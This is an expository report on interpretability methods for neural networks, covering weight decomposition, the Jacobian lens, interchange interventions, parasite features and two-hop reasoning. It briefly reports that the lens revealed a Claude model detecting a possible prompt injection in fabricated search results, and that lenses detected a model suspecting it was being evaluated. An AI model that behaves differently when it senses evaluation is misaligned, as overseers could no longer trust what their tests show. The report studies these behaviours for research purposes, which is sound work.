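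The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across its 24 weight matrices, but only 9,972 were used, with an average of 205 required at each token position. Doubling or quadrupling the limit did not increase the number used, whereas transcoder features kept splitting as the feature lists grew. The next table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model's predictions. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model itself had needed to perform equally well.

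| What remains switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random deletions of unimportant subcomponents | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Each subcomponent scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

A seemingly small difference in loss can therefore correspond to a large difference in ability. The decomposition is also robust only to a limited search for damaging deletions. The distance between the altered and original predictions (their KL divergence) was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition isn't robust to 160 steps or more, though they argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable either.

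VPD found questions that few people would have thought to ask. In the model's second attention layer, one subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another to the word "it". Together they direct attention from the verb back to an earlier "it", as in "it is unusual". They do this even when the "it" belongs to an earlier, unrelated sentence, so the question seems closer to "has 'it' appeared recently?" than to a question about grammar. This computation happens mostly in one attention head and partly in a second. Many other subcomponents are spread across more heads, so studying one head at a time could miss them.

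A second example shows how easily a small circuit can look complete. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched twice for the subcomponents behind this prediction, once with damaging deletions and once without.

| Subcomponents kept | Scaled by importance | Random deletions | Damaging deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (found without damaging deletions) | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
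| 150 (found with damaging deletions) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six form two pathways. One carries femaleness forward from "princess", and the other responds to "lost" by favouring a pronoun. Together they are enough to produce "her", and they even do better than the full model. But the full model also has pathways that favour other words, and the six don't explain what normally suppresses those. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits, since researchers usually test a circuit by deleting everything else at once. The larger graph is a better account, but the team did not try to understand all 150 parts, and damaging deletions still lowered its probability for "her" below the original model's.

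### Weights or activations

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* argues for splitting weights because activations are only the inputs and outputs of a model's computations. This matters for the parity network, whose transcoder reproduced layer 2's activations on the sixteen familiar inputs with a different formula and so gave the wrong answer on 7, 7, 3, 5. The two rank-one matrices are the network's own weights, so they remain correct on that input. Knowing the weights also makes a model easier to edit. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of an emoticon and changed it by hand so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. The edit had about as few side effects as ordinary retraining, though retraining performed better overall.

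VPD clearly outperformed transcoders when each method used its standard training objective, but that lead disappeared when the objectives matched, although VPD still did better on tests that differed from its training. VPD's own developers ran these comparisons on one small model, while other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to models as large as GPT-4. The weights alone also don't show when a subcomponent matters. To find out, a researcher has to consult the second network, which is itself opaque, or rely on a label inferred from examples. The graphs that connect subcomponents, like attribution graphs, use slopes measured on one prompt.

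The two approaches may be complementary. To answer a sub-question, a network must store the answer in a hidden state and have a computation that produces and uses it. Sparse features are better suited to proposing candidates for the stored answer, and subcomponents to proposing candidates for the computation.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that produces candidate sub-questions in the form of words. It extends the logit lens, which reads a hidden state as if the remaining layers added nothing. The J-lens first corrects for what those layers usually do.

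A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each number of one list on each number of another. Gurnee and colleagues computed the slopes from a hidden state at layer l and position t to the final hidden states at that position and every later one. They then averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(l, t) over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t
reading = softmax(W · Norm(Jh)).

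W and Norm are the model's own output weights and rescaling, as in the logit lens. The result is a ranked list of the words that the hidden state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate this general tendency from the state's effects in one context. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the lens also gives each word its own direction in the hidden state. A researcher can therefore use the lens as a probe that requires no labels, or swap one word's direction for another's.

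The lens produced candidates in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the model. 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, came near the end. When a Claude model read search results that the researchers had fabricated, the list included "fake" and "injection". The model had apparently detected a possible prompt injection, which is an attempt to plant instructions in text that a model reads.

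In the parity network, the effect of a left-hand mismatch depends on the right-hand pair, and averaging removes this dependence. A small increase in H1 changes the output by 0.01 per unit if only the left pair differs, by −1.99 if only the right pair differs, and by −0.99 if both pairs differ or neither does (counting the slope of ReLU at zero as zero). The average over all sixteen inputs is −0.99, and it is the same for the other three neurons. The lens therefore computes −0.99(a + b), which is never above zero, so it predicts "yes" every time. It also mixes the two answers into one direction.

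*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and finds that in four open models it did not. It also shows that the lens favours directions whose effect on the output is large, steady over the following tokens and consistent across contexts. An answer that the model uses differently in different contexts may therefore be hard to see. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets the lens's reading as an expectation over future outputs, dominated by a few concepts and the near future. Ostrow and colleagues object that this analysis assumes hidden states follow a bell curve, whereas in transformers a few activations are far larger than the rest.

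Another limit is that the lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept without a short name may not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues suggest ways to build directions for longer phrases but expect that others can improve on them. The lens also produces only a list of words, which doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. Its output is mostly noise in early layers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth. It isn't clear whether the earlier layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens can't read them.

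Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he writes that he is convinced models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives useful access to it. He expects the lens to miss things and produce many false positives, so he recommends it more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. He says he would not have thought of the prompt-injection explanation himself.

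Nanda and two junior colleagues also tried the lens on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to compute the average. Their tests on multilingual text succeeded, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the researchers made mistakes or because the model is weaker. They also noticed a new pattern involving Chinese phrases that Qwen represents as single tokens, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens's readings of ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that could be ordinary prose, and became rarer when extra text made the genre clear. The finding is preliminary, but "is it clear what kind of text this is?" is an example of a sub-question that a researcher might not have proposed.

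The other commentaries mostly discuss the paper's larger claim, that these readable concepts work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, see close parallels but say it has not yet been fully shown that information enters the workspace in an all-or-none way. Researchers from Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities consider the case for a workspace inconclusive. The lens can be useful for finding sub-questions whether or not the comparison holds.

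The J-lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that on one measure, the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. The correct answer ranked 11,184th at the first layer and reached single figures only at the last. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. As Nanda notes, ten prompts worked almost as well as 1,000 in Gurnee and colleagues' tests on much larger models, so the small sample is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-2 may be too small to have much working memory.

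### Asking another model

Some researchers ask a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary sentences. They may copy the state into a prompt and have the same model explain it, or train a second model to answer questions about the first one's activations. A third method, the natural-language autoencoder, has one part that turns a hidden state into text and another that tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. These methods can express relations and longer concepts that the J-lens can't, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they take much more compute and are more likely to make things up.

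The explanation is hard to check because a language model can write something plausible about almost any state. If the prompt mentions a princess, an explainer that says "the text is about royalty" may be picking up traces of the prompt rather than anything the model computed. As with probes, it helps to compare against a text-only baseline. A second language model that sees only the prompt should predict the answer less accurately than the explainer does from the hidden state. Researchers can also change the state in a known way and check whether the explanation changes to match.

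The natural-language autoencoder has a built-in check, since a description that leaves out important information should make the state harder to rebuild. But a good overall score doesn't show that every sentence in the description is correct. To test one claim, a researcher can remove or reverse it and see whether the rebuilt state matches the original less closely.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share a source of error. Nanda makes this point about tests in which natural-language autoencoders and the J-lens both detected that a model suspected it was being evaluated. Both methods rely on the structure of the model's word embeddings, so he counts their agreement as only some support for each.

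### Turning a candidate into a test

A candidate can be tested once someone writes it as a question, says where in the network the answer is, and predicts what a swap will do. The test should use new inputs, because any search will find something that fits the inputs it searched. It should also account for the number of candidates. With 1,000 random swaps per subcomponent, the simple margin of error at 95% confidence is 4.3 percentage points for a single subcomponent. If a researcher screens 10,000 subcomponents and wants 95% confidence in all the results together, the margin grows to 8.0 points.

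Gurnee and colleagues ran such tests on a J-lens candidate. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the readings whatever the task. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The answer to "which language is this?" was therefore readable in every task, but the model used the answer at that location in only some of them.

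The lens can also miss an answer that a model uses. When Claude continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of the line's length. But no numbers appeared in the lens's readings, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the line's length, the numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65, so a researcher using only the lens would have wrongly concluded that the model counts only when asked.

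The "princess" pathway has passed only some of these tests. The candidate question is "is the person just mentioned female?", and its answer seems to reach the output through one subcomponent in the last attention layer. Deleting that subcomponent changes the model's top prediction from "her" to "his", as expected. The six-part circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost". But an earlier part of the pathway responds to scientific text as well as women's names, so the label may be incomplete.

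The next step is to copy the subcomponent's activation from "The princess lost" into "The prince lost", which should change "his" to "her". The, same change would occur if the subcomponent only promoted the word "her", so the test also needs a sentence that calls for a different word. In a model that completes "The prince hurt" with "himself", the same swap should produce "herself" if the subcomponent carries the person's gender, and "her" or no change if it only promotes that one word.

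## Ruling out false positives and rival decompositions

A candidate question can pass a swap test even if the network doesn't answer it. To swap an answer, a researcher needs an alignment map, which recodes a hidden state and specifies which part of it holds which answer. If the map is flexible enough, it can produce the predicted outputs whatever the network does. Philosophers encountered a version of this problem decades before anyone ran such tests on neural networks.

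### Can a rock run a program?

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system runs a computation if we can match its states to the computation's states, step for step. He later argued that this condition excludes nothing. A rock's exact physical state is always changing. Suppose it passes through s1, s2 and s3 while a program passes through A, B and A. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2", the rock counts as having run the program. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern among its molecules must match the program's steps.

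David Chalmers replied that matching one actual history isn't enough. As Geiger and colleagues describe his proposal, the computation's state has several parts, each corresponds to a part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the physical parts mirror those in the computation. The match therefore has to hold in situations that never arose. The rock fails because we defined A and B from what it did, and those definitions don't imply anything about what it would have done if it had started in s2.

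Interchange interventions test networks by the same standard, since a swap often creates a situation that no ordinary input produces. But Chalmers's reply doesn't specify what counts as a suitable part, and in a network the alignment map determines this.

### Why an unrestricted map fits everything

Sutter and colleagues proved that the old problem returns if the alignment map can be any one-to-one recoding. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, on all possible swaps between inputs:

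1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long. This holds for text and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
4. The network has room to place the algorithm's steps in the right order, one neuron per step, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

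The second assumption sounds demanding, but the paper proves that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy it, if we ignore rounding.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Each hidden state comes from only one input, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer and store it in one coordinate. The spare coordinates record everything else. A swap then combines the source's answer with the base's record. Ordinary inputs need not produce that combination, so we can choose which hidden state the map translates it back into. We choose one that leads to the predicted output, which the third assumption guarantees exists. In effect, the map runs the algorithm and the network only turns the result into an output.

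The parity network violates the second assumption because its sixteen inputs produce only nine hidden states in layer 1. As a result, no recoding of layer 1, however complex, can support the rival decomposition that pairs x1 with x3. Language models seem to lose much less information about their inputs, so fewer rival decompositions can be ruled out this way.

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. That map might be an enormous lookup table that nobody could learn from a limited set of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using small neural networks that can run in reverse.

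The researchers began with a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. With rotations, interchange accuracy for the two comparisons fell substantially at the third layer, which suggests that the answers are hard to find there. With a nonlinear map, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights. Accuracy for the hypothesis that the network carries forward a copy of x1 stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers think their maps were too small to find the copy, since the hidden states did seem to contain x1.

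They then tested Pythia models on completing sentences about two people, such as those ending "John gave a drink to", with the right name. The proposed sub-question was whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Of the four sizes they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet the nonlinear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to master the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

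A model with random weights can't do the task, so it violates the theorem's fifth assumption and isn't covered by it. It still gets a perfect score because a well-trained map can control the output once coordinates are swapped. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the model gives its own wrong answer. A swap prevents this cancellation, even when the two inputs have the same answer, because the swapped coordinates differ in other details.

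### Rivals that are one recoding apart

A rival account doesn't need anything so elaborate. Geiger and colleagues give an example that fits the parity network:

| Is x1 equal to x2? | Is x3 equal to x4? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |

No two rows match in both the first and last columns, so the first answer and the verdict together determine the second answer. This makes the recoding from (first answer, second answer) to (first answer, verdict) one-to-one. The recoding gives a rival account in which layer 1 already holds the final verdict and later layers only pass it on.

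Both accounts correctly predict the results of their own swaps. In the swap worked through earlier, the base is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the source is 0, 1, 1, 1, and the original account correctly predicts that the output changes from "no" to "yes". In the rival account, copying the first answer must leave the verdict unchanged. The recoding therefore also changes the second answer, giving a = 1 and b = 0, and the network outputs "no" as predicted. The rival account is correct on all 256 such swaps and on all 256 swaps of the verdict.

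The two accounts are the same in what information they attribute to layer 1, but they differ in which changes count as changing one answer. The weights favour the original account because no neuron in layer 1 receives inputs from both pairs, so none of them could have computed the verdict. The original account also explains faults more simply. In the earlier example of a broken weight, it traces each wrong verdict to one wrong answer, while the rival account has to treat the broken weight as two errors that happen to coincide.

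### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues showed how many explanations can pass when researchers check all of them. Besides the 159 placements that passed every swap in their exclusive-or network, they found 85 circuits that gave the right outputs with the rest of the network deleted. They then listed every way of labelling each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

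Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of placements that passed every swap rose from 8 to about 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one successful placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

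Some of these explanations differ only in unimportant ways. The same algorithm in different neurons counts as two explanations, and a network with spare neurons often has several copies of a step. Exclusive-or also has only four inputs (plus a little noise), which provide little evidence for distinguishing one gate from another. And the labels on a circuit only had to fit its ordinary activations, which is a weaker requirement than predicting the effects of swaps.

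Training networks to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of rival explanations but didn't eliminate them, and the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. A language model's tasks are more varied, but we don't know whether that leaves fewer explanations, because nobody can list them all.

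### The subspace illusion

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a false positive that needs only a rotation. It combines two directions in a hidden state. One varies with the answer, but later layers don't use it. The other can change the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary across the test inputs. Swapping values along a line between the two changes the output, because the first direction differs between inputs and the second affects the output.

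We can build this illusion by adding one neuron, G, to layer 1 of the parity network. G is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise. No other neuron takes G as input, so the network behaves exactly as before. We then test only the eight inputs where x3 equals x4, for which H3 is always 0. On these inputs, we swap along the direction G − H3, which lies at 45 degrees to both neurons.

With 0, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source, the swap raises G to 0.5 and lowers H3 to −0.5. Later layers ignore G, but b is now −0.5, which makes the output positive and the verdict "no". With the base and source reversed, the swap raises H3 to 0.5. Then a = 1 and b = 0.5, so the output is 0.5 − 1.485 = −0.985 and the verdict is "yes". Both results are what we would expect if G held the answer that the network uses.

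| Test | Direction H1 + H2 | Direction G − H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps among inputs where x3 equals x4 | 64 of 64 as predicted | 64 of 64 as predicted |
| Swaps among all sixteen inputs | 256 of 256 | 180 of 256 |
| Verdicts still correct after zeroing the neurons involved, where x3 equals x4 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Makelov and colleagues considered such results misleading because the swap relies on a direction that later layers ignore. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied in 2024 that this is not in itself a fault. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.) A network may store a real answer along a direction that later layers only partly use, so a legitimate swap will change both the part they use and the part they ignore. In the parity network, for example, copying H1 and H2 from a source also overwrites H1 − H2, which later layers ignore, yet that swap is as sound as any in this field. Wu and colleagues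 added that the method still predicts and controls the model's behaviour, which may be all a user needs.

The reply shows that a swap isn't wrong just because it involves an ignored component. The G result is still false, because the swap connects G, which the network never uses, to an output that G doesn't affect when the network runs normally.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, extend this idea to directions that the network does use, but for unrelated purposes. In their main example, they imagine taking a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly and adding a neuron that is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model's outputs don't change. But a map can pick a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the number of the verb. Copying the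 value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man makes the verb plural, as if the model followed the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs".

The inert neuron only illustrates the argument. Real models already have directions that separate inputs by gender, which the paper calls discriminative, and other directions that change the number of a verb, which it calls steering. A parasite feature is a false answer that a map creates by joining the two kinds of direction.

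To see when this is possible, write a swap of one coordinate under a linear map as

h′ = h(b) + t·w, where t = r·(h(s) − h(b)).

Here r is the direction the map reads from, and w is the direction it writes to. A rotation forces the two to be the same. A more general linear map lets them differ, so it can read gender and write number. Let k be how far the swap moves the hidden state along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. The theorem needs a k that meets two conditions:

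k × 2δ > M + θ
k × s < g

Along the discriminative direction, the two groups of inputs lie on opposite sides of zero, each more than δ away, and s is the largest spread within a group. Along the steering direction, the output switches fully one way above θ and fully the other way below −θ. M is the largest distance from zero of any hidden state along this direction, and g is the shortest distance from any hidden state to either threshold. The first condition ensures that swaps between groups always change the output as required, and the second ensures that swaps within a group leave it unchanged. Some k satisfies both conditions whenever g/s is greater than (M + θ)/(2δ).

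For example, if δ = 1, s = 0.2, θ = 1, M = 3 and g = 1, any k between 2 and 5 works. The equivalent theorem for rotations is stricter because a rotation can't amplify anything. It requires tight groups and a δ greater than M + θ, which is 4 in this example.

The theorem has a gap. The proof shows that swaps within a group leave the output unchanged, but an unchanged output matches the false algorithm only if the network's ordinary outputs already match it. A network that adds correctly meets this condition, but one that writes "the woman is" does not. In the experiments on verbs, the researchers counted "no change" as the right result for within-group swaps.

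Those experiments used a map that rotates the whole hidden state and then stretches two of the coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1B, swapping gender with this map strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, more than a plain rotation did. The shift was also larger with this map at the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, where it scored 2.83 on a logarithmic scale and the rotation scored 2.03. In GPT-2 Medium, however, the rotation did as well as the more flexible map. The rotation's best score there was 2.53, more than a twelvefold change in the odds.

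Few researchers would believe that English-language models choose plural verbs for women. The danger lies in a parasite that resembles a sensible hypothesis.

### The carry in Llama 3.1

*Parasite Features* presents the carry in two-digit addition as such a case. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but rotations had failed to find the carry in it in the MIB benchmark. The slightly more flexible map appeared to succeed. For example, the base might be 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which has none. Copying the supposed carry from the source into the base should change the answer from 91 to 81, and at layer 20 nearly all such swaps worked on new sums.

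The researchers then tested whether the same information could produce changes that no carry would cause. They trained new maps to make the answer rise or fall by other amounts, from 1 to 9, when the carry changed. Every map succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. If copying a carry can change a sum by 7 as readily as by 10, a high score for 10 is not evidence that the model uses the carry there.

An ablation supports this conclusion. The researchers deleted the two-dimensional plane that the map used and measured the model's accuracy on ordinary sums.

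| Deleted from layer 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| A random plane (ten trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

The fall of 0.3 percentage points is slightly more than random planes would usually cause, but far less than losing the carry should cause. About 45% of pairs of ones digits produce a carry, so a model that never carried would get nearly half of its sums wrong. Later layers might have made up for the loss, as the paper acknowledges. But Feucht and colleagues found that the same model combines the two numbers in layer 18, so by layer 20 it should need the total and not the carry, and losing the carry there should do little damage.

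The third piece of evidence is a plot the researchers call an intervention landscape. They moved the hidden states of random test prompts to points all over the plane and recorded how the output changed at each one. If a model uses an answer, the direction that separates the prompts is also the direction that changes the output, and each group of prompts already lies in the region that produces its own output. They found this pattern for ordinary subject-verb agreement. For the carry, the prompts separated along one diagonal while the output changed along the other, and all the prompts lay in the middle, where the output did not change.

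The G illusion shows the same pattern. In the plane of G and H3, the test inputs separate along G, but only movement along H3 changes the verdict. In a large model, though, perpendicular directions are only a warning sign of an illusion, because directions at right angles in one layer may still interact in a later layer.

Together, the three results are strong evidence that this plane doesn't hold a carry that later layers use. As the researchers point out, Llama might still work out a carry earlier or store it nonlinearly.

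### Testing the proposed remedies

The most obvious remedy is to restrict the map, but this is not enough on its own. Searches over rotations did not find the false carry, and linear maps scored well on Pythia only once the model could do the task. But the G illusion uses a rotation, and so did the false account of GPT-2 Medium's verbs. Researchers also need to limit how many coordinates each answer gets. A rotation of the parity network's layer 1 can assign H1 − H2 to the first answer, and both H1 + H2 and H3 + H4 to the verdict. The rival account in which layer 1 already holds the verdict then passes every swap, because the "verdict" part contains everything that later layers use. If the verdict gets only one coordinate, no linear map passes all 256 swaps.

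A strict limit can also hide real answers, since networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between a simple map, which may miss a real answer, and a complex one, which may produce an answer that isn't in the network. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and compare it to the unsettled debate over how powerful a probe should be.

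Testing whether the network depends on the supposed answer, as well as whether it responds to it, exposed both the carry and the G illusion. But the ablation has to cover the right space. If we erase only the direction G − H3, every input with G = 1 ends up with H3 at 0.5, and four of the eight verdicts become wrong, so the illusion seems to pass the necessity test too. Zeroing both neurons avoids this mistake. Ablation also can't test the rule about feminine subjects, because the model doesn't follow that rule and so has no performance to lose. Backup copies remain a problem, as they are for any ablation.

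Comparing the result with an untrained network is a good check on the map, because if a map scores 100% on random weights, its score on the trained network is worthless as evidence. This baseline probably won't catch parasites, because they depend on directions that exist only after training, such as the one that controls the number of a verb. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for probes, are better suited to catching them. Changing a sum by 7 is in effect a control task for the carry, and the score for 10 can exceed the score for 7 by at most 3.4 percentage points.

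Testing on new types of input exposes some false positives but not others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map with one set of names and tested it with another, interchange accuracy was low, apparently because the map had memorised details of its training examples. Parasites can pass this test because both of their directions also apply to new words. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, the map made the topic of a review control its sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B. A source sentence about food pushed the model towards "negative" even when both sentences were positive. The researchers trained the map on words such as "film" and "dinner", but when they tested it on others, such as "concert" and "breakfast", the swap still made the target word 37 times as likely relative to the alternative.

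The G illusion fails once the inputs include cases where x3 and x4 differ, because H3 must then carry information of its own. This suggests adding plural subjects to the verb experiment, where every subject was singular.

Geiger and colleagues propose a broader standard, arguing that questions about which maps to allow are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. The rule about feminine subjects fails this standard at once, because it wrongly predicts that an unaltered model will continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are". The carry is harder to dismiss because it predicts the right answer to every ordinary sum. It fails only on predictions that a rival explanation wouldn't share, such as which sums will go wrong after a deletion. So prediction is a demanding test only if researchers choose cases where the candidates predict different results.

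### Whether only one decomposition can be right

Some rival decompositions may not need ruling out. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts and controls the network, even if others do so equally well. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

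This view is most persuasive when the explanations don't conflict. For example, the parity network's finer and coarser questions about x1 and x2 are both true of it. The account that uses the first answer and the verdict also translates one-to-one into the original account, so anyone can convert a prediction from one into the other. The reason to prefer the original is that it matches how the weights divide the computation, which matters to someone who wants to repair the network but perhaps not to someone who only wants to predict its verdicts.

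Accepting several explanations is harder to justify when they disagree about how an input leads to an output. Two such explanations may lead people to edit a model differently or monitor different parts of it, and at most one will be right about a backup pathway that the tests never activated. Permissive standards also lead to more claims about what a network represents. If any successful swap is enough to show that a network represents something, then the parity network represents an answer in G, and Llama represents an instruction to add 7 whenever there is a carry.

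In the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different algorithm just because it uses one more neuron. They suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation should account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and pass several independent kinds of test. They also accept that it may sometimes be impossible to tell which of two explanations is right, whatever the evidence.

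## Applying the tests to two-step factual questions in language models

Language models can complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers call this a two-hop question. The obvious sub-questions are "which state contains Dallas?" and "what is the capital of that state?" Researchers disagree about whether models work out the middle entity, Texas, on the way to the answer, and they have applied most of the tests in this report to the problem.

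### Four ways to reach "Austin"

A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could first identify Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. It could instead use a stored direct association between Dallas and Austin for questions of this kind, without using Texas. It could also do both in parallel and add the results. Or it could produce "Austin" only because the word often appears in text near "Dallas" and "capital".

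*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) illustrates the first two possibilities with the question "Who is the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse?" A model may first identify the spouse, Justin Bieber, and then his mother, Pattie Mallette, or it may arrive at Pattie Mallette without identifying him.

Two parallel routes are the hardest to detect, as the parity network shows. Suppose we add to it the eight neurons of the lookup network, one for each input with an odd number of ones, and connect each directly to the output with a weight of 1. The output on those eight inputs rises from 0.01 to 1.01 and the other outputs stay the same, so all sixteen verdicts are still correct, but the network now reaches every "no" in two ways.

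| Test of H1 and H2 | Parity network | Parity network with a direct route |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that give the predicted verdict | 256 of 256 | 224 of 256 |
| Correct verdicts after setting both neurons to 0 | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

In all 32 failed swaps, only the left pair differs in the base, and the left pair matches in the source. The decomposition predicts "yes", but the direct route still adds 1 to the output, so the verdict remains "no". Swaps can therefore succeed 87.5% of the time even when a direct route could produce every "no" by itself. A high swap score shows that a network uses the middle answer but doesn't rule out other routes to the output.

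### Filtering out shortcuts

Before testing a two-hop question, researchers usually check that the model knows both facts separately. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with MQuAKE, a collection of questions with two to four hops. They studied successful reasoning only on questions where the model got the full question and every step right. This excludes what researchers call shortcuts, where a model answers the full question correctly but fails on one of the steps.

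The check also shows how often models fail to combine facts they can recall. Llama 3 8B could recall both facts for 1,029 of the two-hop questions but answered only 609 of those correctly (59%). The older GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, answered 233 of 531 correctly (44%).

A model that passes this filter could have taken both steps, but may not have. It might know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, and still answer from a stored link between Dallas and Austin. To rule that out, researchers must know that the training data never connected the two cities, which is practical only when they train the model themselves. Because of the filter, the results also describe only questions that the model got right.

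### Reading the middle entity

Two 2024 studies, one by Sohee Yang and co-authors and one by Eden Biran and co-authors, gave early evidence that the middle entity becomes readable in a model's hidden states. Biran and co-authors also found that copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones led models to answer more two-hop questions correctly. One explanation was that models often compute the middle entity too late, leaving too few layers to use it.

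These results suggested that a model resolves the hops in layer order, with Texas appearing at a lower layer than Austin. Liu and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model continue writing. If the continuation mentions Texas, then Texas counts as decodable from that state. The table gives the average earliest layer at which this happened in Llama 3 8B. The subject is the entity named in the question, such as Dallas.

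| Type of question | First middle entity, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In two-hop questions, the middle entity becomes decodable before the final answer on average, as expected. In four-hop questions, the final answer becomes decodable before the first middle entity, which Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. Their report of no inversion for two hops is true only of the averages. Among 258 two-hop questions where both entities were decodable, the answer came first in 37%, compared with 70% for four hops.

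An early answer suggests a route that doesn't depend on first finding the middle entity, but it doesn't show that this route produced the output. The model might compute a weak guess at layer 4, then use the two steps to confirm or replace it. Decoding from early layers is also noisy, and the names of common cities and countries can appear by chance. Liu and colleagues still found inversion after filtering out continuations that were barely related to the question.

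Patchscopes can also make the middle entity appear too early. A hidden state that holds only "Dallas" may lead the model to write "a city in Texas", because the model recalls that Dallas is in Texas while writing the description. Like a powerful probe, the method may infer the entity itself instead of reading it from the hidden state. Even if Texas appeared before Austin, that wouldn't show that later layers used Texas.

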